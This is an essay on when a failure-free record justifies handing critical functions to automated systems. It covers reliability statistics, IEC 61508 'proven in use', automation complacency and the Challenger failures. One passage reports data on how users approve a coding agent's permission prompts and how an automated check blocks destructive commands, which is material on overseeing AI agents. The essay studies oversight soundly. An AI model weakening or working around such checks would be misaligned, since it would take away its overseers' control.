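# Handing critical decisions to automated systems on the strength of a good track record

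## The argument from a good record, and what it assumes

Autopilots, railway signals, systems that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high, and AI agents that write and run computer code all automate work that people used to do. Many such systems go into service with a person watching or a backup device ready. If years then pass without a serious failure, the people responsible can keep paying for these safeguards or remove them, and perhaps give the system more important work as well. Much of their evidence for this decision is the system's *track record*, which covers how often people used it, under what conditions, and how often it failed.

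*Delegation* means giving an automated system authority over a decision or action that a person or an independent device previously handled or could stop. A *critical function* is one whose failure can kill people or cause very large losses or irreversible harm. It is hard to know when a good record justifies delegating a critical function.

Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, recalled a case from his work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010. A company and its partner proposed to use their software in new American power reactors. It was suitable, they said, because it had run for four or five decades with no failures. Loebl's job was to find grounds in the literature for accepting or rejecting that. Written out in steps, reasoning of this kind goes:

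1. The system has performed N times without a serious failure.
2. So its failure rate is low.
3. So it can take over a critical function, or do its present job without a backup.

Both steps are inductive. According to notes Loebl compiled, mostly from other people's work, a safety argument extrapolates from a small set of data to circumstances nobody has yet observed, so the data can support the conclusion but never entail it. The same is true of every judgement about the future, so this is not an objection by itself. But how strongly the data support the conclusion depends on premises that often go unstated.

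### A pump in a cellar

A homeowner whose cellar floods installs an electric pump in a pit in the floor, with a float that switches the pump on when the water rises. The cellar stays dry for six years. The owner stops going down to check during storms, and moves the only copies of the family photographs onto the cellar floor.

The *exposure* behind a record is the amount of use it covers, which one can count in hours, miles, demands or decisions. The pump sat idle for nearly all of its six years, so its exposure is better counted in demands to start, which are what test it. There may have been 150 of those. In *Software Service History Handbook*, a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) make the same point about software that runs only while an aircraft lands, saying it is hardly reasonable to credit it with every hour of the flight. Most of the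 pump's 150 starts came during showers, a few during long storms, and none during a river flood. That mix of inputs and conditions, with their frequencies, is the pump's *operational profile*.

A *failure mode* is a way of going wrong, and the pump has several. If the float sticks in the up position, the motor runs dry and wastes electricity. If it sticks in the down position, the motor never starts and water ruins the photographs. A single failure rate that combines the two is not much use to the owner.

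Suppose the float's cable has been slightly too long since installation and catches on the wall of the pit when the water rises fast. This is a *latent fault*, a defect that is present all along but causes failure only when particular events coincide. It would stay undiscovered through any number of slow showers.

Until recently the owner was a *safeguard*, meaning a person, device or procedure outside the system that can prevent or limit the harm when the system fails. Suppose that twice in those six years the owner found the float stuck and freed it with a broom handle. The cellar stayed dry both times, so the owner remembers the pump as never having failed. But the pump and the owner produced the clean record together, and the owner has just stopped checking. A second pump would help less if it shared a socket with the first, because the storm that floods the cellar may also cut the power.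 Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several copies or channels fail at once for the same reason.

### Four conditions

A record supports a handover when it meets four conditions:

- Enough exposure: people have used the system so often that a failure rate too high for the new role would probably have shown itself.
- The same conditions of use: the new role brings the same inputs and circumstances as the old one, in roughly the same proportions.
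- The same safeguards: whatever person or device caught the system's errors while the record was building up will still be there afterwards.
- Failures that someone would have noticed and counted: had the system gone wrong, the record would include it.

The pump's owner can argue that the conditions of use are the same, since the house and the weather haven't changed. But the safeguard is gone, and the record omits two failures. Whether 150 starts are enough depends on how rare floods must be, because the lower the tolerable failure rate, the more starts it takes to show that the pump meets it.

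Industries that certify safety equipment use a similar list. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, allows a plant to use a component that nobody has assessed under the standard if it is "proven in use". The related standard for process plants, IEC 61511, uses the term "prior use". *Prior use*, an entry by the equipment users' association EEMUA, explains the term as sufficient verifiable experience from very similar applications. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum the user must have, including recorded hours in use, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones. Omron, a maker of industrial controls, quotes the standard's rule that conditions must be the same as before or sufficiently close, and that the user must add analysis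 and testing if they differ in any way.

The 61508 Association does not list a change of safeguards separately, so readers have to infer it from the word "comparable". It does ask for records of firmware revisions, which matter because a new version is best treated as a change in the conditions. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that when only some users install a patch, the service history no longer forms one block, and an evaluator may count only the versions that clearly resemble the one intended for use.

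Civil aviation calls the same idea product service history. DO-178B, the software standard on which Ferrell and Ferrell based their guide, defines it as an unbroken period in which the software ran in a known environment while someone recorded its successive failures. Ferrell and Ferrell write that the concept looks simple but that its use has proved "extremely problematic" in practice. Failures go uncounted when users find a way around a fault and stop reporting it, and vendors may not ask for second reports of a problem they already know about. Much of the record may also be irrelevant, since of 10,000 copies of a program in service, perhaps ten run in a setting like the proposed one. More fundamentally, the argument assumes that the software has repeatedly exercised every function the new role requires, which more hours of service make more likely but do not guarantee.

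The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes and the chance of recovery. DO-178B has 66 objectives for the most safety-critical software and progressively fewer at the levels below. A committee working on ground systems for air traffic discussed setting minimum lengths of service history according to criticality, but reached no consensus. The chance of recovery matters as much as the stakes. If the photographs were on a shelf a metre up, and an alarm rang at the first centimetre of water, the owner would have time to carry them upstairs and could rely on the pump with much less evidence.

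### Three forms of delegation, and how people slide between them

Automated systems can be given different degrees of authority. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An older scale by Sheridan has ten levels, which Smart Information Flow Technologies treats as levels of authority. At level 10 the machine may act without prior approval, and at level 7 it may act on its own but must report to the user. Three forms of authority are enough for judging a track record.

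The system may advise while a person acts, in which case a wrong recommendation does harm only if someone follows it. It may act unless someone stops it, in which case a person has to notice a mistake in time. Or it may act alone, with nobody able to intervene before the action takes effect. A system's record as an adviser is a poor guide to how it would perform acting alone, because the record leaves out the harm that bad recommendations would have caused if people hadn't ignored them.

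An organisation can move from one form to another without anyone deciding to. A person still officially approves each action, but now does so out of habit. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less closely than its possible failures require. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the early 1990s. *Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation instead of checking other available information.

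Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks permission first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by its maker, Anthropic, reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they can be selective when something looks worth reading.

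Experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on a study by Anthropic. This shift from approving to vetoing may be a sensible use of attention, provided users notice when something is unusual.

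### Misuse, disuse and premature trust

Parasuraman and Riley named these errors in 1997. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, commonly because of false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can promote misuse. If a manager removes a backup and leaves one operator to watch forty screens, the manager is partly responsible for the operator's lapses.

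In 2004 Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation*, treated misuse and disuse of automation as failures to match trust to capability. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trusting automation beyond what it can do leads to misuse, and trusting it too little leads to disuse. They also say trust should be specific to particular functions and adjusted as circumstances change. For example, someone who has watched an autopilot hold altitude for years has learned very little about how it lands.

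Lee and See treat a track record, which is evidence of performance, as only one possible basis for trust. People can also go by process, meaning how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation, and by purpose, meaning why its designers built it. Drawing on research about trust between people, they note that trust based on only one of these can be volatile. A simpler reason to look beyond performance is that an owner who inspects the float and its cable may find a fault that no number of dry years would reveal.

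Nobody knows exactly how capable a system is on the day of a handover, so people have to rely on evidence. Trust is *premature* when it goes beyond what the evidence supports for the new role. A premature handover may therefore turn out well because the system happened to be good enough, and a justified one may still end in an accident. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses *overreliance* for accepting a wrong output or delegating when one should not, and observes that people typically do not intend it. When a premature handover goes well, every uneventful month is added to the record and makes the next handover look better founded than it is.

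### The cost of refusing

Waiting for more evidence can cause harm, because the people the machine would replace also make mistakes. Suppose an inspector misses one dangerous fault in 1,000 and a machine would miss one in 10,000. If the inspector stays in place for another 100,000 faults, about 90 more will be missed than if the machine had taken over. If each missed fault kills one person, about 90 people die because of the delay, though it will not appear as the cause in any accident report.

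People can also trust automated systems too little. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues reported in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001) that research had found operators often underused automated aids as well as over-relying on them. Lee and See cite the example of paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits. Ibrahim and colleagues call this tendency "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether, sometimes because they remember its past errors.

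Anthropic offers a comparison that supports this side, though it is arguing for its own product. It had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. An automated check, which blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own data might do better, but they would have to do much better to match the automated check.

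When a person is already checking a machine's work, however, the choice is between the machine alone and the machine with the person. In this test the person added almost nothing. The testers refused only six commands that the automated check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. If their misses had been independent, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Some commands evidently got past both because they appeared harmless, which is a small-scale example of common-cause failure. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense if people read a few important changes more carefully than a long run of routine prompts. The 39% rejection rate for plans makes this plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

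## What a record without failures proves

The amount of exposure needed is mostly a matter of arithmetic if the record meets the other three conditions: the new role has the same inputs, it has the same safeguards, and nobody has missed a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with the same unknown probability p, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large this chance is tiny, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have produced such a record less than one time in twenty. The largest value they cannot reject solves the equation

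(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So after n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and has made 10,000 without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 10,000, or about one error every three days. A system with that error rate has a one-in-twenty chance of ten perfect days, so a company that runs twenty such systems should expect about one of them to have no errors in its first ten days. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 decisions are too few to tell.

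### The chance of lasting as long again

Someone deciding whether to remove a backup usually wants a prediction, such as the chance of a failure in the next year. Littlewood and Strigini derived one by Bayesian inference in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). An assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and revises it using the system's record.

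They assume that failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, so that the time to the next failure follows an exponential distribution. For the prior they use a gamma distribution, a flexible family with two parameters, a and b. It is convenient because the record changes only the parameters: after x failures in t₀ hours, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + t₀. One can think of a and b as failures and hours that the assessor has, in effect, already seen. After t₀ hours with no failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

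[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

An assessor who knows nothing might set a and b close to zero. When the record contains no failures, though, that leads to a distribution that doesn't add up to one and is useless for prediction. Littlewood and Strigini instead treat every failure rate as equally likely at the start, p(λ) = 1, which amounts to a = 1 and b = 0. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then

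t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for five years without failing has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of failing in the next five.

They admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since it gives a failure every second as much weight as a failure every century. But they argue that different ways of representing ignorance cannot change the result by several orders of magnitude, and that classical statistics generally agrees to within a factor of ten. Here the agreement is closer, because after t₀ hours without a failure the flat prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, the same bound as the rule of three.

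Suppose a product has logged 3 million hours without a failure, a figure taken from the alarm software that failed in the North American blackout of August 2003. It runs day and night at 100 sites, which will add 876,000 hours in the coming year. The chance that no site has a failure that year is 3,000,000 / 3,876,000, or 0.774, which leaves about a 23% chance of at least one failure. If the true failure rate were at the 95% bound of one per million hours, the chance of at least one failure would be 58%.

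The same formula gives much better odds over short periods. The chance of getting through the next 30,000 hours without a failure, or about twelve days at 100 sites, is 99%, which is one reason to extend a deployment in stages.

The 23% figure depends on the assumptions that all the sites run the same version on the same kind of input, the failure rate stays constant, the sites fail independently, and someone notices every failure. It also depends on the assessor knowing nothing about the product except its hours of operation. This last assumption is the harshest, and most attempts to improve on the figure start by dropping it.

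### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's most quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Testing cannot show that software meets a target of at most one failure per billion hours. An assessor with no prior knowledge of the software's reliability must see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it a 50% chance of doing so again. That would take about 114,000 years with one copy running continuously, or 114 years with 1,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the target would take three times as long.

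Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion and examined two possible ways around it. One is to model how reliability grows as engineers find and repair faults. They showed that such models cannot remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system suggest why. After its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289. After its 130th, it had run for 74,364, and the estimate was 1,054. Almost twelve times as much testing had produced less than a fourfold improvement. Engineers repair the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the faults that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults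 each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair also weakens the system's earlier record as evidence, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini write that the only way to be confident that it hasn't seems to be another long run without a failure.

The other way around the problem is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and let the majority outvote a faulty one. If versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is the product of their separate chances of failing, which is much smaller than either. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Experiments had found that separately written versions do improve reliability,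 but by much less than independence would imply.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They started from the American road fatality rate for 2013, which is quoted as 1.09 per 100 million miles in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Driverless fleets have since begun to drive distances on this scale, but few test programmes could do so before launch.

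### Evidence from design and proof

People who assess a real product almost always know something about it already: who built it, by what methods, and perhaps that someone has proved parts of it correct. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether such knowledge could make up for what a failure-free record leaves unproven, and were mostly pessimistic.

Suppose the target is an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and the product has run for 1,000. Whether an assessor can conclude that it meets the target depends on what they believed before the test. In one worked example, the assessor must already have given the product a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raised that chance by only four percentage points.

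A strong belief in a development method is also hard to justify. If all n earlier products of the method met the target, an assessor with no other information should give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting it. After ten successes out of ten, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short, and it would take an enormous amount of use to establish that the first ten succeeded. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

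In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) found a better use for this kind of evidence. Simple software sometimes has no dangerous faults, and then it cannot fail dangerously however long it runs. So if an assessor can justify a probability P that the software has no such faults, its chance of running for any period without a dangerous failure is at least P. For a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life, an assessor could be 90% sure of no accident by showing either that its probability of failure per demand is at most one in 100,000, or that there is a 90% probability that it has no dangerous faults.

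They then combine P with the record. They make no assumption about how unreliable the software is if it does have a fault, and instead use the failure probability that makes the prediction worst. This is an intermediate value, because the clean record has already ruled out a very high probability and a very low one would do little harm. With P at 50%, a year without failure guarantees a better than 80% chance of another such year, compared with 50% when starting from ignorance. With P at 90%, the guaranteed chance exceeds 95%.

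For the 100 sites with 3 million clean hours, even a P of 50% cuts the chance of a failure next year from 23% to at most about 7%. The guarantee weakens over longer periods, eventually falling to P. Someone must also justify the 50%. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest drawing on an organisation's record with similar products, but concede that nobody can know for certain that those products were free of faults.

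Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and people who merely follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini and Povyakalo's search for the worst case is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference*. The method addresses the practical difficulty that nobody can justify a complete prior. An assessor may have grounds for one or two statements about a system's reliability, but not for a probability over every possible failure rate. One of Salako and Zhao's examples, a safety system that acts on demand, shows the steps:

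1. The assessor chooses the claim to test, which here is that the system fails on at most one demand in 10,000.
2. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Here the assessor is 75% confident that the developers met their own, stricter target of one failure in 100,000 demands.
3. Infinitely many priors agree with that statement, and the assessor keeps all of them.
4. The system handles n demands without failing. Each prior now changes by the usual Bayesian rule, which multiplies the weight on every possible failure probability x by (1 − x)ⁿ and rescales the total to one.
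5. Of all the resulting levels of confidence in the claim, the assessor reports the lowest.

The search in the last step turns out to be short. The worst prior puts 75% of its weight at exactly one failure in 100,000 and the other 25% just above one in 10,000. Among the values that meet the developers' target, the first is the least likely to produce a clean record. Among those that break the claim, the second is the most likely to produce one. The reported confidence is therefore

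0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

Confidence rises to 88% after 10,000 clean demands and to 95% after about 20,500. The rule of three would require 30,000. An assessor who could justify starting at 90% confidence rather than 75% would need only about 8,300. Prior evidence can therefore reduce the amount of testing by a third or by nearly three quarters, which may decide whether a test programme is affordable, but it can't reduce it enough to make testing for one failure in a billion hours practical.

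A prior that seems conservative because it starts out pessimistic can still lead to optimistic conclusions. If an assessor believes that any faulty system would fail almost every time, a single success is nearly enough to convince them that the system has no faults. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the worst prior depends on the observations, the statistical model and the claim, so a result that is conservative for one question may not be for another.

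### Doubts about independence

The calculation above still assumes that trials are independent. But a driverless car may make several mistakes in a row when conditions change suddenly, and none during a long stretch of easy traffic. Salako and Zhao therefore add a second unknown to the model, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The trials are independent if this equals the overall failure probability, and failures cluster if it is higher. The assessor states how likely clustering is, and the search for the worst case proceeds as before.

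As clean trials accumulate, confidence in the claim rises for a while and then falls. One possible explanation for the record is that the system is very reliable, but even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands will almost certainly fail at least once in a million. The other is that the outcomes are perfectly correlated, so the entire record amounts to a single trial. A system that fails one time in ten would then have a nine in ten chance of producing a spotless record, however long the test went on. In practice, this could mean that all the test cases were easy, or that the program checking the results was broken and passed everything.

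Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence from a record without failures. In one example, a system has passed 100,000 tests and the assessor does not believe it can be entirely free of faults. If the assessor were certain that the tests were independent, the 99% upper bound on the system's failure probability would be about one in 21,000. Even a 0.35% suspicion of clustering raises that bound to one in ten.

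If the software might have no faults at all, further success no longer undermines confidence, but it can't produce certainty either. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 10% suspicion of clustering, confidence levels off at about 87.5%, however many more tests the software passes. An assessor has to rule out the other explanation for the successes directly, by checking how the testers chose the inputs and whether the checking program can recognise a failure.

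A few failures can help support the claim that a system is reliable. An isolated failure followed by a long clean run shows that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated and that the people keeping the log were able to notice a failure. However, each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing the claim needs.

### Failures of an unknown kind

The homeowner's pump could fail with its float stuck up or stuck down, and only one of these flooded the cellar. Logs often record that a system failed without recording how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied how this omission affects safety assessments. Their example is a driverless car's monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should.

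Knowing the type of failure matters only once the record contains one, but then it matters a great deal. In one example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a target of about one failure in nine billion decisions, and has to reach 95% confidence in a looser bound. Suppose the monitor gets there after some 900 billion clean decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions to regain the lost confidence, while one who doesn't would calculate a requirement a thousand times smaller.

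Those figures assume that the assessor can rule out a probability below one in a quadrillion for either type of failure. Without that assumption, confidence drops to zero after one failure of a known type and never recovers. The evidence left open the possibility that a good monitor never fails in this way, so a determined sceptic can treat the failure as proof that the monitor is not good.

It is fair to be uneasy about a method whose result depends on the difference between zero and one in a quadrillion, and no test programme could reach numbers like these anyway. Still, lumping failures together can be optimistic even when it feels cautious. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types of the failures work out the answer for every possible division of the failures between types and report the lowest.

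### "Proven in use" and its critics

IEC 61508, the source of the "proven in use" rule, includes figures for software in Annex D of its seventh part. The annex is guidance, not a binding requirement. It gives the length of failure-free history needed for each *safety integrity level* (SIL), the standard's scale of how reliable a safety function must be. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its table. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives a table of his own. Both apply the rule of three, as the figures for continuously running systems at 95% confidence show:

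| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours in Annex D, from Daniels and Tudor | Failure-free hours in Ladkin's table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 300 million |

The annex calls for ten times as many hours as Ladkin does because its hours are meant to show that a system has reached the better end of a band, while Ladkin's are meant to show only that the system is inside the band.

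Ladkin supports statistical evaluation but thinks the annex has too little detail for non-experts to apply it successfully. He describes a common case in which a company wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system that has run for 100 million hours without failure. That is more than three times what his table requires, but only a third of the figure in the annex. His main objection is that the arithmetic assumes the chance of failure in the next moment is the same whatever has happened so far. An operating system accumulates internal state as it runs, so its chance of failing can't be constant: it is close to zero just after starting up and close to one moments before a crash.

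The company could treat each run from start-up to shut-down as a single trial. But then the input to each trial is the whole sequence of events during the run, including their timing, and probably no such sequence has ever occurred twice. The company would have to show that future runs will draw on the same distribution of sequences, which Ladkin considers close to infeasible. Annex D nonetheless describes its approach as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems.

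He also gives two examples of how a record can mislead when the conditions seem to match. Some critical software stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records will usually contain no operation in that mode. If the combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs differ from the old ones at only a single point. In the other example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

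Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the statistical model for most software. A program whose counter overflows at 65,536 will run correctly 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without failure before failing on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor also deny that a million copies running for an hour each provide as much evidence as one copy running for a million hours.

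Ladkin and Littlewood give the usual reply, which is that software fails in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur, but nobody knows when they will recur, and the probabilities describe that uncertainty. This is a good answer for faults triggered by unpredictable inputs, but not for the leap-year fault. If 100,000 copies had run over the same four years, they would have accumulated 3.5 billion failure-free hours, enough for the most demanding row of Annex D, and then all failed on the same morning. This is why the earlier example had to assume that the sites fail independently.

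Aviation certifies software without such numbers, relying instead on how people developed and checked it. According to Daniels and Tudor, DO-178C, the successor to the DO-178B standard, warns against assigning failure rates to software on the basis of its level. They defend this approach by pointing to nearly 30 years of service and a world fleet of 27,012 commercial jets, with no aircraft lost in passenger service because software certified this way failed to implement its requirements correctly. In the accidents where software played a part, it did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. Their defence is also an argument from a good record, though that record covers a great deal of use. Tudor's company sells a verification tool of the kind the paper recommends.

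The statistics do work for some systems. Ladkin's example is a protection system in a nuclear plant, which starts from a known state, responds to a short burst of readings and then resets, so each demand is a separate trial. The reliability target also matters. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Engineers who needed more protection had to add separate safety mechanisms. To show a failure probability of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, 30,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure would be enough.

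## Why a record may not carry over to a new role

Engineers can rarely test other systems as realistically as nuclear protection systems. A system's record usually comes from whatever work it happened to be doing, with whatever help it had.

### A rare condition becomes common

Suppose a hospital uses a program to calculate drug doses. The program makes one dangerous error per million doses for adults and one per thousand for children, but children receive only 1% of the doses. Its overall error rate is

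0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 errors per million doses. A second hospital, where children receive 20% of the doses, then adopts the program. The rate there is

0.80 × 0.000001 + 0.20 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000201

or 201 per million. That is about 18 times as high, although nobody has changed the program.

In practice nobody knows the two error rates. Suppose the first hospital has only a clean record of 100,000 doses. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 100,000. But only 1,000 of those doses were for children, so the record can't rule out an error rate of 3 in 1,000 for them. A rate that high for children would mean 6 errors in 10,000 doses at the second hospital, twenty times the bound calculated from the whole record. For the second hospital, the 100,000 clean doses may be no stronger as evidence than 5,000.

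For any number of conditions, the same shortcut is to divide the exposure by the largest factor by which any condition's share of use grows. If a condition in the new role never occurred in the old one, that factor is infinite, and the record gives no assurance about that condition.

The shortcut requires knowing which conditions matter. For software this is often unclear, because failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable load. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another. They added that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" a site puts on software, which is needed to convert a record from one site to another. Engineers ran into this problem in 1996, when the first Ariane 5 rocket failed while running guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4.

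Handing decisions over to a system can change the mix of cases it receives, even if it stays in the same place. For example, nurses at a hospital might have always taken complicated cases to a pharmacist and used a dosing program for the rest. If the hospital then relies on the program for every dose, the program will start to receive the complicated cases, which its record barely covers.

### The safeguard did part of the work

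Now suppose that a pharmacist checks the program's doses. If the program makes a dangerous error with probability p, and the pharmacist catches a fraction c of the errors, patients come to harm with probability

p × (1 − c)

The accident rate is the program's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the pharmacist misses, so the better the pharmacist, the more it understates the program's error rate. One accident per 100,000 doses could mean that the program errs once in 1,000 doses and the pharmacist catches 99% of the errors. It could also mean that the program errs once in 50,000 doses and the pharmacist catches half. Removing the pharmacist would multiply the accidents by 100 in the first case and by 2 in the second, and the hospital can't tell from its accident record which case it is in.

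The pharmacist would have to log each correction to show how often the program itself makes mistakes. If the log has 100 corrections for every accident, the program's own error rate is about 100 times the accident rate. Similar evidence was missing before the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients overdoses. Some of its software came from an older model, whose hardware interlocks had hidden the software's faults.

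Maintenance is a safeguard too. Feynman (1986), in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, noted that the designers wanted the shuttle's main engines to last for 55 missions. Technicians had to replace one high-pressure pump after every three or four missions' worth of running, and another after every five or six. The engines' flight record therefore came from engines with fairly new pumps, and it would have been a poor guide to what would happen if NASA had cut the maintenance.

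### Failures that people count as successes

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to them, but on earlier flights hot gas had eroded some rings and blown past others. On one flight the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

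Feynman objected that this misused the term "safety factor". If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, and the beam was never supposed to crack, the design has failed even though the bridge is standing. Nobody understood why erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so nobody could say that it wouldn't be three times worse on the next. Officials had a formula for predicting erosion, but the data points lay as much as a factor of two above and below the fitted curve. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next".

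The count of safe flights was weak evidence anyway. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, and by the rule of three, 24 safe flights show only that the chance of loss per flight was probably below about 1 in 8. The worn seals were much more informative about the danger, but people judged the shuttle by its safe landings and treated the wear as a detail.

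The engines' turbine blades show how a record can stay good while the standard used to judge it changes. NASA had started with an FAA rule: a design qualifies for a given running time if two samples have each run twice as long without failure, and a cracked blade counts as a failure. Then inspectors found cracked blades in a fuel pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Under the old rule, the limit should have fallen to about half that time, but the limit became 1,375 seconds. The answer to objections was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them.

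NASA eventually stopped counting cracked blades as failures unless they broke completely. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Inspectors would find cracked blades and replace them before they could break. Feynman conceded that this might be safe, since three engines had run for long periods with a few cracked blades without any breaking off. But the perfect record now depended on the new definition and on the inspectors.

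The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision in the following decade, called the general process the *normalisation of deviance*. People accept a small departure from what the design allows, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the standard for judging the next one. On her account, this can happen without anyone breaking rules or hiding evidence. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, because engineers sometimes discover that an anomaly is harmless. Feynman's test was whether anyone could explain the anomaly. If people tolerate it only because nothing has happened yet, they have learned very little. Experiments have found, however, that people often judge a near miss much as they would a success.

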